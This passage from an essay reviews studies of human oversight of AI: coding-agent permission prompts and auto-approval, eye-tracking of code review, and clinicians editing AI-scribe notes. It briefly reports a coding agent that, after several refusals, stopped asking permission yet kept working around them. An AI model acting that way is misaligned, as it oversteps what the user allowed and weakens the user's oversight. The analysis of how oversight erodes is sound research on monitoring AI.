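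*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that the approval prompt usually shows only the command, on a single line. That may reveal little about what the command will do. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a command that builds a project containing a malicious component. The command looks harmless, but running it lets the component read the key file the developer uses to log in to other machines. The developer could read the prompt very carefully and still approve it.

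| The user's choice | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Approve | The agent carries out that one action |
| Refuse | The agent doesn't carry it out, but may look for another way to finish the task |
| Always allow | The agent no longer asks about commands of that kind |
| Auto-approve | The agent no longer asks about anything |
| Interrupt | The agent stops partway, and the user has to undo anything it has already done |

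One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) refused several of a coding agent's requests for permission. The agent then stopped asking but kept working, and the developer couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the earlier refusals.

Users often interrupt an agent to correct a misunderstanding. In one session from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a user asked for a change to a project's README file, but the agent began installing software instead. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word.

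Approval comes before an action, but an interruption often comes after it, and interrupting an agent won't bring back a file it has just deleted. Zhong and colleagues collected public reports of agents damaging or leaking files. Among the cases where it was clear whether the user could recover from the harm, 40% involved some permanent loss. This isn't a typical rate, because people are more likely to report disasters than near misses.

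### More auto-approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compares Claude Code users by how many sessions they have had. A turn is the work the agent does after one message from the user.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approve | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

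Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run, watch what it does and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, users can oversee an agent well without approving every step, as long as they can intervene when it matters.

This is plausible. In her first week, the billing developer might approve fifteen commands one by one without noticing that the agent is rewriting the wrong part of the program. By her sixth month, she might ignore the individual commands but notice that the work is going wrong and stop it. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), and 57% said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed.

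Anthropic also reports that, among its own staff, interventions fell from an average of 5.4 per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December. Over the same months, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, as judged by Claude. People have less reason to step in when the agent succeeds more often, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that staff became careless. But the figures don't show whether staff watched as closely as before, or how much of the fall came from their growing experience rather than from improvements to the agent.

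### What interruptions can't show

An interruption shows that the user noticed something or changed her mind. For the other 91% of turns, the interruption rate can't show whether she was watching closely or was away from her screen.

Users often interrupt an agent for reasons other than to correct it. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also interrupted because they already had enough help (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed the requirements (5%).

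Users also interrupt more often to keep the agent on task than to prevent damage. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% said they intervene because the agent has misunderstood the task or is heading in the wrong direction, and 34% because it is about to run a risky or destructive command. Permission prompts exist largely to stop such commands, so someone who stops approving each action and watches the agent instead may get better at steering it but worse at preventing harm.

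Longer turns could also explain the rise. Suppose a user has the same small chance q of interrupting at each action. The chance that she interrupts a turn of n actions is then

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If she interrupts 5% of turns that are five actions long, q is about 1%. With the same q and twelve actions per turn, she would interrupt 11.6% of turns. That is more than the 9% Anthropic observed, so experienced users could interrupt more turns while paying less attention to each action. These lengths are realistic. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found about five actions per prompt when the user seemed to be a novice at the task and twelve when the user seemed to be an expert. But it classified people by their skill at the task, not by how long they had used the agent, so the calculation shows only that the explanation is possible.

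Some of the extra interruptions may also be replacing refusals, because a user who has turned off the prompts can no longer refuse a command and has to interrupt the agent to stop it.

As with code completions, the comparison may partly reflect who keeps using the tool. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have wanted to give the agent more autonomy from the start. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that new users approved each action partly because that was the default setting.

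Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells the agent. In the same report, it advises against rules requiring people to approve every action.

### What a near-constant yes shows

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026, users were accepting 97% of prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

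Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are inattentive. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. A plan is easier to read than a command, and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for changes. A plan also determines many later actions, so it may be sensible for users to concentrate their attention there.

To test whether people would notice a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, ostensibly for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code users refuse 3% of all prompts, so testers who had already seen many prompts were only slightly more likely to refuse a dangerous command than users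 are to refuse any request.

This is much better evidence of poor checking than the 97%, but the 13.6% may not apply directly to professionals at work. The testers worked in a test environment with no code or customers of their own to protect, and the economising account predicts less checking when there is little to lose. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares people who saw it early with others who saw it late. The fall also happened within a session, so it doesn't show what months of use would do. And Anthropic used the results to promote an automated alternative, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

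If prompts catch so little, turning them off may not reduce real checking much. A developer who switches to auto-approve in her third month may have stopped reading the prompts in her second week. The rise in auto-approval would then be a sign of inattention that began long before.

Counting sessions with full auto-approve also misses partial auto-approval. In June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules allow any Python program, which in practice means almost any command. People don't necessarily choose such settings because they trust the agent. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports that in a test of a new permission system, 13 of 16 participants chose "Always Allow" simply to get rid of prompts. Only three said they read the prompts carefully. Salerno and colleagues likewise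 warn that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline rather than a preference.

### Do people who delegate more watch more closely?

In a survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve actions without close review more often, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting the agent's access. If experienced users replace approvals with another kind of oversight, developers who grant more autonomy should take more precautions elsewhere, but Wu and colleagues found no sign of this. However, the survey didn't establish how closely developers watched the agent while it ran, which is the form of oversight that Anthropic's explanation depends on.

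Among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for everyone else was 67%, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Reviewing the code can't fully make up for careless approval, because some actions leave no trace in the code. For example, an agent that reads a password file and sends its contents elsewhere may still produce a good fix for the refund logic.

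The 65 developers who worked on systems where failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did. This is hard to explain if developers were saving their effort for the checks that matter most, unless they had other protections or expected someone else to catch the mistakes. The developers described their own behaviour at a single point in time, and Wu and colleagues discarded almost two-thirds of submissions as incomplete, rushed, duplicated or otherwise unreliable.

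Of the 107 software practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful about requests over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another had become more cautious after reading horror stories about agents. Most respondents (76.6%) said they look more carefully when a request would let an agent write, delete or gain greater privileges. Nearly a third (31.8%) said they watch an agent less closely once it has performed reliably, which could be earned trust.

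No other agent maker seems to have published figures on oversight by length of use. The best independent logs come from Baumann and colleagues, who collected almost 18,000 sessions that developers had chosen to share publicly. In Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns. They corrected the result, rejected it or reported that it didn't work after about 46% of prompts. Both rates stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026, although the share of sessions in which agents wrote virtually all the committed code rose from under 20% in February to over 50%.

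These developers kept objecting as they handed over more of the writing, which is evidence that they hadn't stopped looking altogether. But someone can report that a button doesn't work without having read any code. The logs also track calendar time rather than each user's experience, and new users kept joining.

### Experience with the agent and knowledge of the task

Anthropic suggests that experienced users may interrupt more because they have better instincts about when to step in. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, however, skill in Python predicted whether the 36 participants found and fixed faults that the supplied checks had missed, but experience with agents didn't. Beginners fixed 17% of these faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The exact percentages are unreliable because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers,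 and such a small study could easily miss a modest benefit from experience with agents.

Participants' confidence did not reliably indicate whether they had succeeded. In 79% of the cases where they failed to fix such a fault, they rated their confidence in the solution four or five out of five. A developer may feel she has learnt when to trust an agent without having become better at noticing its mistakes.

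Anthropic's report on expertise also suggests that knowledge of the task matters. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, and Claude rated how much each user seemed to know about the task. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert if she knew exactly which rules a bookkeeping script had to follow. When sessions ran into trouble, 15% of experts' sessions still ended in success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 4% of novices' sessions. Novices abandoned 19% of these troubled sessions, while the other groups abandoned 5% to 7%.

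This fits the idea that people need to understand the work to steer an agent. But it can't show that experts check more, because Claude's rating was partly based on what users asked it to verify and whether they corrected it. The report also doesn't compare people by how long they had used the agent, and a user in her 750th session could still be trying a task she knows nothing about.

The February comparison will be harder to repeat now. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. In this mode, an AI classifier screens actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, instead of the user being asked to approve them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Many new users no longer start by approving each action, so a later comparison could find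 little difference in auto-approval between new and experienced users, even if people still become less careful with time.

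## Where reviewers look and for how long

Eye trackers record where on the screen a developer looked before approving a change and for how long, which activity logs don't. Two studies found that programmers looked longer at code when they knew or believed AI had written it, while an earlier one found that students looked less closely at code when they were writing it with AI. All three compare conditions within a single session, so they can't show whether people look less closely after months of use.

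### What an eye tracker measures

An eye tracker films the eyes and estimates many times a second where on the screen they are looking. Software then divides the recording into fixations, when the eye rests on one spot, and saccades, the jumps between them. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) took 60 samples a second and counted a fixation when the gaze stayed on the same word or symbol for more than 200 milliseconds, or about 12 samples.

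Researchers also mark areas of interest on the screen, such as a function or a set of tests. The dwell time on an area is roughly

dwell time = number of fixations × average length of a fixation

Researchers who treat dwell time as a sign of checking rely on what *EyeLayer* (2026) describes as the eye-mind assumption, that a fixation lasts as long as the mind needs to process what the eye sees. But Yabesi, Amini and colleagues note in *An Eye for Trust* (2026) that longer fixations may also mean someone is struggling to extract information. A developer who stares at the refund logic for a minute could be working through an example in her head or struggling to understand the code.

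Saccade length is the distance the eye jumps. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, use it to measure thoroughness, because short jumps suggest line-by-line reading and long ones suggest skimming. But a long jump can also come from following the code's logic, as when a reviewer looks from a function call to the function's definition further down the file.

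People can look at the right place and still miss what is wrong there. In *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014) analysed eye-tracking data from eight experienced radiologists reading mammograms. The median dwell time was 1.8 seconds on abnormalities they reported and 1.6 seconds on those they missed.

A short look can also indicate skill, since an experienced reviewer may know where faults tend to be. In *Radiology AI Lab*, four readers with different levels of experience interpreted 32 CT scans. The more experienced readers made shorter fixations, which the paper associates with competence and lower mental load. Al Madi (2022), in *How Readable is Model-generated Code?*, interprets fewer, shorter fixations as a possible sign of poor inspection. Both interpretations are reasonable, and researchers can only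 choose between them if they also know which errors people caught.

### Less attention when writing, more when reviewing

Al Madi had 21 computer science students write a text-based version of Minesweeper. They spent 20 minutes working with Copilot, 10 minutes typing while a human partner watched and commented, and 10 minutes watching and commenting while the partner typed. The eye-tracking results cover 15 students, because some recordings of people with glasses were unusable.

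| Average for each word or symbol of code | With Copilot | Typing, with a partner | Watching a partner type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time | 585 ms | 696 ms | 664 ms |
| Number of fixations | 2.10 | 2.38 | 2.33 |
| Length of first fixation | 273 ms | 284 ms | 279 ms |

Students spent 16% less time looking at each word or symbol with Copilot than when typing with a partner, and 12% less than when watching a partner, mostly because they looked at each one fewer times. Al Madi also saw some students accept suggestions with little or no inspection, and warns of complacency and automation bias.

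But there was also more code to look at. Over equal periods, sessions averaged 19 lines with Copilot, 11 with the student typing and 15 with the partner typing. If the lines were similar in length, multiplying lines by time per item suggests that students spent about 45% more time looking at code with Copilot than when typing, and about 12% more than when watching their partner type. This is a rough estimate, and the difference in code length is uncertain (p = 0.03). Still, students could have inspected each line less closely because there was more to read, without trusting Copilot more than a person.

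The way the code appeared may also have affected how long people looked at it. A person types gradually, so the eyes may rest on each word as it appears, whereas Copilot can insert a whole block at once. Some of the extra looking in the human sessions may therefore have come from typing, or watching someone type, rather than from checking.

Tang and colleagues instead asked people to find and repair faults. Their 28 participants, mostly students, had 20 minutes for each of three Java programs containing faulty code that Copilot had generated. The researchers told half of them that Copilot had written the code. Eleven of the other 14 said afterwards that they hadn't realised this.

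| | Told that AI wrote the code | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Faults fixed | 57.7% | 44.6% |
| Fixation time per task | 254 seconds | 207 seconds |
| Average fixation | 0.49 seconds | 0.44 seconds |
| Self-rated effort | 6.4 | 5.6 |

The informed group looked longer and fixed about 1.5 more of the 12 faults per person, on average. Both groups received the same code, so this is better evidence about the effect of knowing that AI wrote it, but it is still fairly weak. The difference in fixation time is at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.050), and the difference in average fixation length passes only a looser threshold (p = 0.09). Tang and colleagues measured about 20 aspects of gaze, behaviour and workload, so a couple would likely pass that threshold by chance.

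Participants also said they checked selectively. One said they would trust an AI with repetitive blocks of code but double-check the details of the logic.

Khojah and colleagues ran the study closest to professional review. They recruited 32 practitioners from 20 organisations to review four Python files of about 77 lines each. The participants had worked in the software industry for an average of seven years. People had written all of the code, and the researchers had added faults to it. In two of the files, comments attributed one or two segments to a fictional AI tool. Each of these segments carried the label for some participants and not for others.

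Reviewers spent about 15 seconds (60%) longer on a 25-line segment when it was labelled, and about five seconds (33%) longer on a six-line segment with nested conditions. The label made little difference for very short or simple code. Saccades were about the same length, 85 to 110 pixels, with or without the label.

Because the code was identical, its quality can't explain the extra time. But besides naming AI as the author, the label quoted the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and the editor highlighted the labelled segment. Seven participants treated the prompt as a description of what the code should do and repeatedly looked back and forth between the two. They may have looked longer partly because they had a prompt to compare the code with. A highlighted label that named a human author and quoted a task description would help separate the effect of naming AI from the effects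 of the highlighting and the prompt.

Labels that have nothing to do with AI can also change how people look at code. Yabesi and colleagues asked 37 students to review six patches (small code changes), some labelled high priority and others low. The high-priority label increased students' visual effort and made them rate the patches' quality more highly. Students said the priority hadn't influenced their decisions, and it had no effect on whether they accepted the patches.

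### What reviewers said and what their eyes did

Many participants in the study by Khojah and colleagues said they reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly. But their saccades didn't get shorter, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that participants spent more time on this code without reviewing it more thoroughly. The researchers describe a gap between how carefully developers think they review and how carefully they do.

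This conclusion depends on saccade length being a good measure of thoroughness. If a reviewer reads every line twice at her usual pace, she spends twice as long on the code and most people would call her more thorough, but her average saccade length hardly changes. The data show that reviewers' descriptions matched the increase in time but not the saccade measure.

Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the code but didn't count how many each reviewer found, so we don't know whether reviewers found more in the labelled code. They cite a 2017 study by Chandrika and colleagues in which people who looked longer at faulty code tended to find more bugs, which fits the results of Tang and colleagues. The extra seconds may have been useful.

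Some people also looked more carefully than they said they did. A test manager with six years' experience trusted AI-written code more than human-written code and said they paid little attention to labelled segments unless they had time to spare, but their gaze recordings showed that they spent more time on those segments. Another 20 of the 32 participants said they had treated all the code the same way, but the researchers saw that they also tended to give the labelled parts some extra attention.

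These mismatches add to the reasons for caution about surveys in which developers describe their own checking, and they run in both directions.

### Why the studies disagree

The students in Al Madi's experiment knew when they were using Copilot, so awareness of AI can't by itself explain why they looked less while the other two groups looked more. The difference in tasks is a more likely explanation. Al Madi's students had limited time to build a game, so checking code left less time for writing it. The other participants had been asked specifically to review or repair code. Similarly, in the aviation experiments, people missed automation failures when they had other work to do, but not when monitoring was their only task.

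A 2025 study by Welter and colleagues supports this explanation. It found that developers scrutinised suggestions from AI less than those from human partners, according to *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (Burelli, Calefato and colleagues, 2026). So a developer might inspect a colleague's AI-written pull request closely but accept her own assistant's suggestions with little thought.

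Expectations may also have changed. Copilot was a new product in 2022. By the time Khojah and colleagues ran their study, many participants distrusted AI-written code because of earlier experience, and their employers often had policies that called for careful review. One game developer said that strangely complex code probably had a reason behind it if a person wrote it, but looked suspicious if an AI did. The studies also differ in their participants, tasks and comparisons, so they don't show that developers became more careful between 2022 and 2026.

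People may also behave differently when a camera is following their eyes. Khojah and colleagues tried to make the eye tracking less intrusive by having the researcher in the room face away. Being watched probably made people more careful with all of the code, which wouldn't explain a difference between labelled and unlabelled segments. But the label may have suggested the study's purpose. The researchers hadn't mentioned AI in the invitation, but they told participants before the review that company policy required developers to label AI-written code. Someone who guessed the purpose might have deliberately inspected the labelled segments.

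Having AI on the screen doesn't necessarily draw attention away from a medical image. In *Expert gaze as a usability indicator of medical AI decision support systems*, people reading dental X-rays looked at the software's controls and lists for 5.5 seconds with AI and 2.3 seconds without it. They looked at the X-ray itself for 54 seconds with AI and 49 without, a difference that could easily be chance. This study also compares work with and without AI, not earlier and later use.

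### Do looks get shorter with repetition?

In their one-hour session, Khojah and colleagues found that neither a file's position nor earlier exposure to labels had a credible effect on how long people looked at the code. Four files may be too few for a decline to develop, though.

Longer sessions do show people speeding up. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues reanalysed six studies of people reading medical images without AI. Wherever the researchers had recorded times, readers spent less time on each case as the session went on. The changes in accuracy varied much more:

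| Session | Time per case | Abnormal cases caught | Normal cases correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 mammograms | −16% | +15 points | +8 points |
| 50 mammograms | −23% | −7 points (not significant) | +7 points (not significant) |
| 60 bone X-rays | −18% | −1 point (not significant) | +27 points |
| 100 chest CT scans | −9% | −41 points | +3 points (not significant) |

Readers of the 27 mammograms became both faster and more accurate, which is consistent with getting better at the task. Readers of the CT scans sped up least but missed far more abnormalities by the end. So we can't tell from a fall in viewing time, even a large one, whether people are checking better or worse. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues caution that the original studies weren't designed to measure change within a session. The CT images also scrolled at a fixed speed, which may have limited how much faster people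 could read them.

Eye tracking during the session of 50 mammograms showed that radiologists spent an average of 0.6 seconds less looking at abnormalities at the end than at the start. The time they took to first look at an abnormality did not change.

In other laboratory work, some people skipped the source. Participants in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) answered questions about videos over three rounds. The number who asked an AI without watching the relevant part rose by 15% for short videos and 17% for long ones. However, when the AI began giving misleading answers, the share who asked it and then checked its answer against a short video rose from 7.9% to 15.7%. Some people evidently noticed implausible answers and checked them, as the economising account predicts, but most did not.

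Few studies have tracked the same people's eyes over several days. In the five-day experiment with security warnings, Vance and colleagues found that more than half of the fall in fixations occurred between the first and second days. The overnight recovery also shrank over the week. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017) argue in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, an earlier paper from this research, that single-session experiments are therefore valid substitutes for longer ones. That may be true for a week of nearly identical warnings. Extending it to months of AI output, which differs each time and which people need to read for their work, requires a much larger assumption.

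Cars with partial automation are a closer parallel, because they steer and control their speed while the driver remains responsible for watching the road. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 45 people complete five simulator drives over 9 to 13 days. Drivers looked away from the road about 20% of the time, with no significant change across the drives. But the system warned them if they looked away for more than five seconds at once or ten seconds out of thirty, which would have prevented a large decline in their attention to the road.

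The average share of time people spend looking away can also stay the same while the length of each glance changes. Someone who looks away for twenty per cent of a minute could take twelve one-second glances or three four-second glances, and the longer glances leave more time for something to go wrong unseen. Among drivers whose system worked without interruption, glances away appeared to lengthen over the first four drives and then shorten in the fifth, but Nkusi and colleagues didn't test whether this was more than chance.

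On the last drive, the automation failed to react to a roadworks barrier. Of the 22 drivers who had experienced no earlier interruptions, 19 intervened only after passing the speed limit sign in front of the barrier, and two hit an obstacle. The researchers didn't stage a failure on the first drive, so it is unclear whether repeated use had made drivers slower to respond.

Studies on real roads give stronger evidence of a decline. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) recorded when drivers handled electronic devices or took their hands off the wheel. Among those using Volvo's Pilot Assist, the chance that a driver seemed disengaged more than doubled between the start of the trial and the end of the month, according to *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, a summary from IIHS, the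 American road-safety institute behind the research. A follow-up with 29 drivers in three groups, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, also found more disengagement with Pilot Assist than in manual driving during the second fortnight, but the pattern differed between groups.

These trials followed the same people for weeks, but measured what drivers did with their hands and devices rather than exactly where they looked. Driving, like flying, also demands more continuous attention than most office work.

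No published study appears to have tracked professionals' eyes over months of AI use, or compared professionals by how long they had used AI. Burelli and colleagues found no difference between undergraduate and graduate students in how AI affected their physiological responses, but they grouped the students by academic seniority, not by how long they had used AI. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026) is a pilot study that tracked three radiologists' eyes to see how AI-drawn boxes on chest X-rays affected their visual search. Tang and colleagues call for long-term studies of professional developers in real workplaces.

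Such studies may become easier to run. *GAZEAIDE* (Albarazi, Zakharov and colleagues, 2026) describes a research prototype that uses an ordinary webcam to estimate which parts of the code a developer looks at and for how long. It also records the text on the screen and conversations with AI assistants. Researchers could use such a tool to compare how the same developer reads similar changes in her first and sixth months, if she agrees to have her eyes tracked at work.

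## Clinicians checking AI notes and recommendations

Hospitals have months of records of what clinicians change in AI-drafted notes, whereas eye-tracking experiments seldom last more than a few days. Two large studies from 2026 use such records to compare clinicians with themselves over time, but their results seem to conflict. Clinicians in Sweden spent as long editing notes after their first two months as before, while physicians in the United States kept more of the AI's text unchanged as they gained experience. Neither study measured the notes' accuracy, so they cannot show whether clinicians missed more errors.

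### Correcting a draft and judging advice

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts a note for the patient's medical record. The clinician corrects the draft and signs it. She can check it against her memory of the consultation, though that may be less reliable after ten more patients. She has to notice both false statements and omissions. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, points out that omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reader has to notice that something is missing.

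Other systems give advice, such as marking a possible tumour on a scan or warning that a new prescription could interact with a drug the patient already takes. The clinician can examine the same scan or chart herself, then follow the advice or override it. An AI-written note, by contrast, may contain dozens of claims, and she accepts all of them with one signature.

A clinician who isn't paying attention can deal with a draft note most quickly by signing it, but with an alert by dismissing it.

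### Editing time in Sweden

*Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated* (Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,295 clinicians at a large Swedish healthcare provider between April 2024 and October 2025. The clinicians, two-thirds of them general practitioners, spent a median of 93 seconds editing each note. The median was 84.0 seconds in each clinician's first two months and 84.5 seconds in the rest of the study.

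Editing time here means the time between the first and last change a clinician made in the scribe's software, including any pauses but not any reading before the first change. If a doctor reads a note for two minutes and then corrects a dose, the measure counts only a few seconds. If she fixes a typo, takes a phone call and fixes another typo, it counts the whole call as editing.

The bigger problem is that the researchers excluded notes with no recorded edits. Of the 376,596 notes the scribe generated, they excluded 138,196 for this reason and another 2,247 because editing had apparently taken more than three hours, which left 236,153. Suppose a doctor edits 60 of her first 100 notes and 30 of a later 100, and always takes about 90 seconds when she edits. Her median editing time would stay at about 90 seconds even though she edits half as many notes.

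Sanmark and colleagues tested for this by counting unedited notes as taking zero seconds.

| | First two months | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Median editing time, edited notes only | 84.0 seconds | 84.5 seconds |
| Median editing time, all notes | 20 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Notes with no recorded edits | 42.4% | 41.2% |

On average, clinicians didn't become more likely to leave notes unedited. This is much better evidence against a decline in checking than the 93-second median that the paper emphasises.

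The figures don't quite fit together, though. The 138,196 unedited notes are 36.7% of the total, but the shares for the two periods are both above 41%, and the overall share should lie between them. The overall median of 93 seconds is also higher than the median for either period. The comparison may have weighted every clinician equally, regardless of how many notes each wrote. If so, the heaviest users probably left a smaller share of their notes unedited than occasional users did.

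The researchers also didn't know what happened to each unedited note. Users told them that some clinicians transferred these notes to the medical record unchanged, some edited them after transferring them, and some discarded them and wrote their own. A stable share of unedited notes could therefore hide a change in behaviour. Suppose a doctor always leaves 42 of every 100 notes unedited. At first she discards 20 of those and files 22 unchanged, but later she discards five and files 37. She would then be putting far more unedited AI text into patients' records, but the figures in the table would stay the same. The scribe logs which notes clinicians transfer, but the researchers didn't have those data for individual notes. Sanmark and colleagues say a later study could recover them.

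The setting may also have kept clinicians editing. The scribe counts as a medical device under European Union rules, and clinicians can't transfer a note until a mandatory review period has passed, though this doesn't ensure that anyone reads the note. Managers can monitor how often staff edit and transfer notes, and users received about five hours of training. Clinicians who can sign a draft immediately and unmonitored might behave differently.

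Three of the six authors have a financial interest in Tandem Health, the company that makes the scribe. Two are employees with stock options and one is the chief executive. The lead author is married to one of the employees. The paper says Vartiainen, who has no ties to the company, performed all the statistical analyses, but its list of contributions also credits a Tandem employee with some of the formal analysis. However, the paper suggests that editing time stayed flat because the tool is easy to learn or because most of the learning happened during training, and it doesn't present the flat editing time as evidence of vigilance.

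### More text kept in the United States

Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin (2026), in *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare*, followed 1,868 physicians in a six-hospital network that introduced an AI scribe called Abridge. They measured the share of AI-written text that physicians left unaltered in the notes they kept. They compared each physician with their own first month of access and adjusted for the calendar month. Because physicians got access at different times, this method can separate the effects of experience from those of updates that reached everyone at once, which was hard to do with the pull request review records.

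| Change in share of text left unaltered, in percentage points | Months 2–5 | Months 6–12 |
|---|---|---|
| All physicians | +4.0 | +10.8 |
| Primary care | +18.1 | +30.5 |
| Other specialties | +1.5 | +7.3 |

The 30.5-point rise conflicts with another result in the same paper, which reports that the share jumped to about 80–85% as soon as physicians got access and stayed broadly stable afterwards, in primary care as well as in other specialties. A share that starts at 80% can rise by at most 20 points. If the rise held up, it would be the strongest evidence that clinicians accept more of an AI's work as they gain experience with it.

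The most likely explanation is that the model includes months before physicians had access to the scribe, when the share of AI text they accepted had to be zero. It uses the same 27,639 observations as the paper's comparison of behaviour before and after access. Part of the apparent rise may therefore come from physicians starting to use the scribe, so I would not rely on the 10.8 points as a measure of how much their editing changed.

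Other changes in the study are easier to interpret. By months 6–12, physicians were 11.5 percentage points more likely to keep an AI-generated note rather than discard it. That makes the hidden shift in the Swedish data more plausible, since a doctor who stops discarding drafts may file more of them unedited. Physicians also spent less time writing notes after they got access, and less still after the first three months.

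Physicians may have been checking less, but they also recorded about three more minutes of audio per note. Aslim and colleagues suggest that physicians learnt to give the scribe more information and so had less to correct. A doctor who says her examination findings aloud, for example, doesn't have to type them in afterwards. The researchers also mention that the mix of patients or physicians may have changed.

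Abridge lets physicians highlight any part of a note to see the matching passage in the transcript. Counting how often they do this in their first and twelfth months would measure checking more directly than tracking how much of the text they leave unedited.

A third study, *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026), compared clinicians' AI-assisted notes with their own conventional ones in 14 emergency departments where clinicians chose when to use an AI scribe. Among 164 clinicians who wrote both kinds of note, the median difference in active editing time was ten seconds, on notes that typically took 18 or 19 minutes. So they weren't simply approving the AI's drafts unchecked, although the researchers excluded notes with zero seconds of editing. The Swedish study made a similar exclusion.

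Kashiouris and colleagues also illustrate why editing is hard to compare over time. During the main study, the typical user chose the scribe for 16% of their notes. By early 2026, 77% of active users chose it for more than 40%. The researchers suggest that clinicians start with the visits that suit the tool and then use it for others. If the later visits produce worse drafts, clinicians could spend the same time editing each note even while checking less carefully.

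### Edits and errors

Many edits do not correct errors. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor et al., 2026) reports on a two-month pilot with 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, in 2024. Physicians left 14.9% of 960 notes unedited and changed a median of 9.0% of the words. Averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

Physicians in the pilot also rated 356 drafts for errors. They found omissions in 18%, invented information in 11.5%, and irrelevant or misattributed information in 9.3%. In 19 drafts (5.3%), they found an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft included an instruction for a patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which wasn't the plan, and another wrongly listed a patient as having diabetes.

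If serious errors were equally common in the 143 unedited notes, about eight of those notes would contain one. The true number could be close to zero if physicians read every draft and left only the good ones unedited, or higher than eight if nobody read the unedited notes. There is no way to tell from the pilot which is true, because the researchers didn't link the ratings to the editing data.

The ratings suggest that physicians often edit sound notes. They had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated, but they edited 85% of the notes in the other sample. If the two samples are similar, physicians edited more than half of all notes without having an error to correct. In interviews for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians described correcting errors and restoring missing details, but also rewriting text to suit the norms of their specialty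 and to withstand scrutiny from billing departments and lawyers.

Much of the editing also involves cutting text. In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared AI drafts with the final notes of 241 clinicians. The final notes contained over a quarter fewer medical terms, both everyday and technical. Of the 207 clinicians with enough data to classify, 28 edited very heavily and four changed almost nothing. A hospital's average amount of editing could fall because a few heavy editors left or stopped polishing their prose.

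Edits also don't necessarily make a note better. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), physicians reviewed notes from simulated consultations, some of them written by an AI system. They believed there was a clinically significant reason to edit in 40% of instances. But independent evaluators who compared edited and unedited notes found no statistically significant improvement in the quality of care. The paper cautions that the usual ways of rating notes may not work well for AI-written ones.

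Human review can still greatly reduce errors when drafts are poor. *For the record* cites research in which review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

### Drafted replies to patients

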